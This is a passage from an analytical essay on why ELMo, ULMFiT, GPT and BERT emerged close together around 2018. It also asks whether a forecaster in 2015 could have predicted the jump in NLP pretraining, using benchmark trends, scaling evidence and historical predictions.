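Four systems appeared in less than a year, which looks like more than a coincidence. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. Many discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because rivals dropped their own work when they saw the result in print. Merton held that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

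Applying this to 2018 means first removing the systems that copied one another.

| System | First public result | What it built on | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | November 2017 | The same group's TagLM | Yes |
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | AWD-LSTM and fine-tuning in vision | Largely |
| GPT | June 2018 | Sentiment neuron, transformer, and the examples of ELMo and ULMFiT | Partly |
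| BERT | October 2018 | GPT, ELMo and the transformer | No |

BERT was clearly connected to GPT, since Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two. GPT was only partly independent of the earlier work. OpenAI placed it in a line that runs from word2vec and Skip-Thought to CoVe and ELMo, but its ancestor, the sentiment neuron, is older than ELMo and ULMFiT. That leaves ELMo and ULMFiT as two largely independent discoveries of the general recipe. Their order is uncertain, because Howard says he had his first working example several months before ELMo. As Merton would have expected, there was also some rediscovery, since ULMFiT partly repeated Dai and Le's method.

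Two results close together are weak evidence of a common cause. Suppose that two teams each succeed at a random moment in a period of L months. The probability that they succeed within d months of each other is

P = 1 − (1 − d/L)²

Two dates chosen at random from the 35 months between Dai and Le's paper and BERT would fall within two months of each other about one time in nine (P ≈ 0.11).

Related work from 2017 strengthens the case for a common cause. The sentiment neuron and TagLM came out of different laboratories that spring, and CoVe followed in August. The common cause could be better LSTM language models, since TagLM used Google's from 2016 and ULMFiT used the AWD-LSTM. It cannot be the transformer, because none of the 2017 systems used one, and neither did ELMo or ULMFiT.

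Research attention could also explain why the methods appeared so close together. Once TagLM and CoVe had shown gains from something richer than word vectors, more people had a reason to work on the problem, and they would have succeeded at about the same time even if the technical means had existed for years. We can't tell from the clustering which explanation is right, but it does count against a purely personal one. Howard traces his confidence to decades of thinking about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. If that had been essential, Peters and colleagues would not have reached a general method at about the same time without it.

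### The hardware lottery

Research attention and computing power may not be separate explanations. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that run badly on existing systems look unpromising, so researchers abandon them. Her main example is neural networks. The central methods existed by the 1980s, but researchers took them seriously only after graphics processors made them fast. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later another team did comparable work with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

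Hooker's argument better explains the gap between vision and language than a lack of imagination does. Sutskever recalls that convolutional networks were "such a great fit for the GPU" that he expected them to run unbelievably fast, and AlexNet confirmed this in 2012. Vision researchers soon had a powerful network to reuse. LSTMs gained much less from the same chips because they have to process words in order, while word2vec ran quickly on ordinary processors. A language researcher who chose word vectors over a large LSTM in 2014 was choosing the method that suited the available machines. Nvidia's 2016 LSTM routines reduced this disadvantage shortly before the burst of work in 2017. The timing fits Hooker's account but proves little by itself.

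Slow hardware made LSTMs unattractive but not impractical. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained a very large one in early 2016, and Howard trained his overnight on a gaming card. The hardware lottery can explain why few people were looking for a method like ULMFiT, but it doesn't show that nobody could have found one earlier.

Hooker's argument applies more strongly after 2017. The transformer suited the chips so well that most researchers stopped improving its rivals. Merity describes one of his later recurrent models on his website, State of the Smerity, as "alternate research history", an attempt to show that a different design could still achieve strong results with few resources. Some of the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer may therefore reflect years of tuning that LSTMs never received.

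## Could a forecaster in 2015 have anticipated the jump?

The friends who told Howard that pretraining definitely would not work were wrong, but their forecast could still have been reasonable. To judge whether it was, we can consider a question that someone could have asked at the end of 2015: will one pretrained model beat specialised systems on most public tests of language understanding by the end of 2018?

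The answer depends partly on whether separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network count as a single network. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. If such copies count, the forecast would have come true in October 2018 with BERT, or arguably in June with GPT, which had the best results on 9 of 12 datasets. If one set of weights must handle every task, nobody had managed it by the end of 2018. The looser reading is better because it matches the jump described so far.

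The forecaster may use only what was public by 31 December 2015.

| Subject | Public by then | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a language model | Dai and Le's paper | ULMFiT, January 2018 |
| Reusing a network trained on general text | Skip-Thought and BookCorpus | TagLM, April 2017 |
| Large language models | A best single-model perplexity of 51.3 | Google's 30.0, February 2016 |
| Architecture | LSTMs, sometimes with attention added | The transformer, June 2017 |
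| Tests | IMDb, SNLI, finding names, paraphrases | SQuAD, MultiNLI, GLUE |
| Evidence against reuse | Skip-Thought's weak results on sentiment | Mou and colleagues' experiments, March 2016 |

Some knowledge existed but was private. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by October 2015, for example, but did not publish the result until January 2016.

### Extending benchmark scores

The simplest forecasting method is to extrapolate from past results. Few tests had enough history for that, since even SNLI was only four months old.

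IMDb had a four-year record. The best error fell from 11.11% in 2011, when the dataset came out, to 7.24% in Dai and Le's paper. That is a fall of about 10% a year, because

(7.24 / 11.11)^(1/4) ≈ 0.90

Three more years at the same rate would bring the error to about 5.3%. ULMFiT reached 4.6%.

The TagLM paper by Peters and colleagues lists earlier results for finding names in news text. The best F1 it gives for 2011 is 89.59, from a system that used lists of known names. By 2015 another system had reached 91.2 by also linking names to entries in a database. Continuing that gain of 0.4 points a year would give about 92.4 by the end of 2018, compared with BERT's score of 92.8.

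So the method worked fairly well on both tests, and it predicted no jump because scores on them hardly jumped. The large gains came on tests that were too new to have a trend. A forecaster also can't tell from a trend in scores what kind of system will achieve future ones. An improved specialised network could just as well have reached an error of 5.3% on IMDb.

### Extending computing power, text and perplexity

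A forecaster could instead have predicted how much text and computing power researchers would have in 2018. There was already enough text in 2015, and computing power was fairly predictable. Google's translation network of 2014 took 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. On chips twice as fast, the same number of processor-days would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, slightly more than GPT or the smaller BERT used. Nobody was publishing such totals in 2015, but a careful reader could have calculated them from the number of processors and the training time.

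Perplexity was harder to forecast because the best single-model figure had not improved for about two years, and Google's large improvement came only weeks after the forecaster's deadline.

Even perfect forecasts of compute, data and language model quality would not have told a forecaster whether pretraining would help with understanding tasks. For example, the forecaster could have known that a laboratory in 2018 would use 10²⁰ FLOPs to train an excellent language model on several billion words, and still not have known whether the model could help a system decide if one sentence contradicts another.

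The closest thing to an answer in 2015 was a small set of results in Dai and Le's paper. They pretrained their autoencoder on three collections of text and tested it on snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

| Text for pretraining | Approximate size | Error on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| The snippets themselves | Under 250,000 words | 20.3% |
| IMDb reviews | 18 million words | 18.6% |
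| Amazon film reviews | 7.9 million reviews, about 100 times as many as IMDb's | 16.7% |

Each roughly hundredfold increase lowered the error by a little under two points. Dai and Le also started an LSTM from word2vec vectors trained on the same Amazon reviews, and its error was 23.3%. So the benefit came from pretraining the rest of the network rather than from better word vectors.

This was evidence that more unlabelled text leads to better task scores, but extrapolating from it would have been risky. There were only three data points, and Dai and Le got the first one down to 19.3% just by tuning the settings further. All the text was about films, so the series gave no evidence on whether other kinds of text would work. Another hundredfold increase would have required almost 800 million film reviews, which nobody had.

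### Two precedents from computer vision

The third method is analogy. In vision, researchers went from AlexNet to widespread reuse of pretrained networks in about two years. If Google's translation network was the counterpart of AlexNet, reuse should have become widespread in language by late 2016. If the counterpart was Dai and Le's paper, it should have become widespread by late 2017. Either way, a forecaster in 2015 could have anticipated the jump, and would have expected it a year or more before it happened.

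But vision also offered a discouraging precedent for pretraining on unlabelled data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe it in a review of deep learning for *Nature*. From 2006, researchers trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training them on labelled data, which helped revive interest in neural networks. Purely supervised learning, which uses only labelled data, then did so well that it overshadowed the older approach.

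A sceptic in 2015 could have expected language to go the same way. On this view, pretraining was a temporary aid for networks that were hard to train, and researchers would drop it once they had better training methods and larger labelled datasets. Dai and Le's DBpedia results fit this view, since better training on the labels made pretraining almost unnecessary, and SNLI suggested that large labelled datasets were coming.

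The two precedents support opposite forecasts. To choose between them, a forecaster needed a view on the disputed question of whether predicting text teaches a network something that labelled examples don't.

### The missing link between perplexity and task scores

All three methods lacked evidence that a language model with lower perplexity gives better results on other tasks. With that evidence, a forecaster could have used computing power to predict perplexity, then used perplexity to predict benchmark scores.

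Peters and colleagues published some of the earliest evidence of this kind in April 2017. They tried different language models in TagLM's system for finding names and trained each version ten times from different random starting points. The "±" figures are standard deviations over those runs.

| Left-to-right language model | Perplexity | F1 alone | F1 with a right-to-left model added |
|---|---|---|---|
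| None | – | 90.87 ± 0.13 | – |
| Their own, one layer | 47.7 | 91.40 ± 0.18 | 91.62 ± 0.23 |
| Google's, two larger layers | 30.0 | 91.66 ± 0.13 | 91.93 ± 0.19 |

The better language model gave the higher score in both columns. A difference of 0.26 points is small, but with ten runs on each side its standard error is only about 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Peters and colleagues also found that language models trained on news helped a system label scientific papers, which suggested that the training text did not have to come from the same field as the task.

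The direction was encouraging, but the size of the effect was not. Going from a perplexity of 47.7 to 30.0 added 0.26 points, so each halving of perplexity was worth about

0.26 × ln 2 / ln(47.7 / 30.0) ≈ 0.39 points

Reducing perplexity from 30 to 1, the lowest possible value, takes about 4.9 halvings. By this estimate, even a language model that always predicted the next word correctly would add less than two points to F1. A forecaster who extrapolated from this table in 2017 would have predicted no jump.

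That conclusion would have been wrong for at least two reasons. Systems for finding names already scored above 90, which left little room for improvement, while entailment and question answering had more. Peters and colleagues also kept their language models frozen, so the table provides no evidence about fine-tuning.

The first systematic scaling curves came later still. In December 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found that the results followed power laws, in which

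error ≈ a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants for each task. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which is easy to extend. But these were curves for networks trained and tested on the same task, so they did not supply the missing link. They also arrived one month before ULMFiT.

The curves could even have misled a forecaster about architecture. Gundlach and colleagues list Hestness's paper among the studies that found little difference in slope between architectures. A reader of those studies would have expected a new design to save the same proportion of computation at every scale, but the transformer saved a larger proportion as runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a contrary result, which found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech, but it dates from 2021.

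### What people predicted at the time

Many prominent researchers expected neural networks to transform language processing soon. Manning (2015) collected several of their remarks in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*. In November 2014, Geoffrey Hinton said that "really understanding text and videos" would be among the most exciting areas of the next five years. In June 2015, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called language understanding the next big step. At a workshop that summer, Neil Lawrence compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights, waiting for deep learning to flatten it.

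Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, was more doubtful. He thought results were weaker in language than in vision, and he was not convinced that combining huge amounts of data with "black-box" learning was the right approach to language.

Manning agreed with the first point and was "much less convinced" by the second. Deep learning had suddenly cut errors by 25% or 50% in speech and vision, but gains in higher-level language tasks had been more modest. He wrote that this could easily remain true, because dramatic gains might be possible only for signals such as sound and images. Most of the progress in language, he observed, had come from word vectors rather than deep networks. He hoped more people would work on how networks could build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, instead of using word vectors to gain a couple of per cent. He described well what was missing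 but did not suggest that predicting text might provide it.

A University of Toronto group that included Sutskever and Hinton came closer to the mechanism in 2011. They trained a recurrent network with 4.9 million weights to predict the next character, using eight graphics processors for about five days. They suggested that with millions of units and billions of connections, brute force alone might do much better. This was four years before Dai and Le, and the network they described would have been larger than even the larger BERT, which had 340 million weights. But they were talking about predicting text more accurately and did not propose using the network for other tasks. Their results also gave mixed support for scale, since ten times as much Wikipedia text lowered the error only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character.

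Karpathy (2015), in a widely read essay on recurrent networks, trained small LSTMs on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and the Linux source code. He found that one unit had learned, without explicit supervision, to track whether the text was inside quotation marks, because this helped the network predict the next character. He estimated that about 5% of the units were interpretable. OpenAI's sentiment neuron, two years later, was the same kind of evidence with a much more useful feature. Karpathy presented his finding as an example of the power of end-to-end training and did not discuss transferring such features to another task.

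LeCun and colleagues named two ingredients that later mattered. They expected systems for understanding sentences and documents to improve greatly once those systems learned to attend to one part at a time, and learning from unlabelled data to become "far more important in the longer term". But they discussed the two separately. They described attention as part of recurrent networks, and they expected language understanding to change within a few years but learning from unlabelled data to take longer to become important.

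Howard's prediction is the most specific, though it comes from his own memory. He told Latent Space that about two years before ULMFiT, he gave a popular conference talk to an audience that included many language researchers. He recalls telling them that transfer learning was the key and that language would have its own version of ImageNet. People asked questions afterwards, he says, but nobody followed it up. He also describes reasoning that to reliably finish sentences like one in Wikipedia about a law a particular president signed in 2016, a model would have to know that the world contains people, objects and events.

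The table sorts these statements by what they got right.

| Statement | Direction | Mechanism | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto group, 2011 | Right about predicting text | Scale, but without reuse | None given |
| Jordan, September 2014 | Doubtful | Doubted large data with general-purpose learning | None given |
| Hinton, November 2014 | Right | None given | About right for text |
| LeCun and colleagues, May 2015 | Right | Attention and unlabelled data, separately | About right for language, too late for unlabelled data |
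| Karpathy, May 2015 | Right | Learned features and attention, but without reuse | None given |
| Dai and Le, November 2015 | Right | Pretraining and fine-tuning, for similar tasks | None given |
| Manning, December 2015 | Undecided | None given | None given |
| Howard, about 2016, as he recalls it | Right | Transfer from a general network | None given |

People therefore often predicted the direction correctly but rarely the mechanism. None of these people predicted when the mechanism would arrive.

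Surveys from the period don't show whether researchers expected the jump. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities. The typical answers were 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing a high-school essay. These are distant human-level milestones, and the answers don't include a probability that one pretrained network would beat specialised systems by 2018.

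### Working out a probability

The question can be split into four steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

P = P(tried) × P(general | tried) × P(large | tried, general) × P(in time | all of these)

Two hypothetical forecasters have read the same papers by the end of 2015, but one is sceptical about pretraining and the other is optimistic. The percentages below are illustrative judgements of what each might reasonably have said.

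| Step | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make a serious attempt to pretrain a whole network on broad text | 60% | 80% |
| If so, what it learns helps on most kinds of understanding task | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the gains are large enough to beat specialised systems on most tests | 30% | 50% |
| If so, this happens by the end of 2018 | 60% | 70% |
| All four | 2.7% | 19.6% |

On the second step, the sceptic would point out that Dai and Le tested only classification, that their language model made results worse on Rotten Tomatoes, and that Skip-Thought did poorly on sentiment. Vision researchers had also largely abandoned pretraining on unlabelled images. The optimist would point out that results on Rotten Tomatoes improved steadily with more text, that Skip-Thought did well on sentence relatedness, and that Karpathy had found a unit that tracked quotation marks.

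They disagree much less about the third step. Neither had much evidence about it, and neither knew that a far more efficient architecture was 18 months away. Specialised systems were improving quickly, and Dai and Le had only narrowly beaten the best earlier result on IMDb.

If the sceptic adopts the optimist's number for only the second step, the sceptic's total rises from 2.7% to 7.6%. Doing the same for only the third step raises it to 4.5%, for only the first to 3.6%, and for only the fourth to 3.2%. The sceptic and the optimist therefore disagree mostly about the second step, whether predicting text teaches a network something generally useful, which nobody had measured.

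Multiplying the probabilities of the steps tends to give too low an estimate, because it counts only one route to the outcome. A network pretrained on labelled data, such as translations or SNLI, could also have produced a "yes", and in 2015 many researchers would have thought that route more likely. With a few percentage points added for such routes, about 10% seems fair for someone without a strong view. An informed person could reasonably have said 3% or 25%, but more than 50% seems hard to justify.

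### Hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes the optimist look better than the evidence warrants. The optimist gave the actual outcome about seven times the probability that the sceptic did. Someone who trusted both equally in 2015 should therefore raise their trust in the optimist from 50% to about 88%.

That calculation works only for a forecaster chosen in advance. Suppose that 1,000 researchers had each backed one of 20 promising ideas at random. About 50 would have picked pretraining without any special insight, and interviewers would later seek them out. Howard says he had been thinking for nearly 30 years about whether a machine could learn from enough text, so his interest in the idea before 2018 doesn't show that he foresaw when it would work.

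A fairer test is to score every prediction a person made in the same document. Karpathy was right that attention was the most interesting recent idea in neural network design. He also wrote that word-level models' advantage over character-level ones was "surely a temporary thing", but the successful systems of 2018 used words or pieces of words. (ELMo built its word vectors from characters but still predicted whole words.) He expected recurrent networks to become a critical component of intelligent systems, but the transformer soon began to replace them in language. He was also confident that vision systems would come to examine images through a series of learned glances. LeCun and colleagues expected much of the progress in vision to come from the same approach, but it did not become standard.

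Some readers drew much larger conclusions from the same evidence. One shared Karpathy's essay in a forum post, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and took it to imply that "strong AI may be near". Anyone who credits the optimists of 2015 with anticipating pretraining should also count their other forecasts.

There is a good reply to all this, which is that the experiment was cheap. Nobody had to settle the question by argument when a run like ULMFiT's would have taken about 15 hours on one 2015 card. Take the sceptic, who gives a 25% chance that pretraining on text helps in general. Suppose a trial on several kinds of task would succeed 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were not. After a success, the sceptic should believe it with probability

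(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 57%

and the overall forecast would more than double, to about 6%. That is still low, but a few days of computing would have been a small price for it. Howard's friends can be excused for thinking the idea would probably fail. Their confidence that it would definitely fail is harder to excuse, because it discouraged a test that cost almost nothing.

The reply is weaker for the jump than for the recipe, because a short trial can be misleading. Suppose someone in 2015 had thought of a network built only from attention and compared it with an LSTM for eight minutes on one graphics card, using about 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues' curves, extended below the range they measured, suggest the attention network would have been about four times as efficient. At GPT's scale, it was probably 20 to 77 times as efficient. A researcher who assumed the advantage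 stayed constant would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of 5 to 19. With settings tuned for LSTMs, a short trial might have shown no advantage.

Small trials of pretraining had the same problem. A forecaster who saw the language model fail on Rotten Tomatoes, but didn't notice how little text it was trained on, would have wrongly lowered their expectations for pretraining.

### How later forecasters have done

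Later forecasters had published scaling curves and many more benchmarks than were available in 2015, but they still tended to underestimate progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. However, progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than they expected.

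In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. A forecaster in 2015 would have had to predict how a new method would perform on tests that mostly had not been written yet, whereas the tournament's forecasters were predicting scores on existing tests, with a clear trend in the underlying technology.
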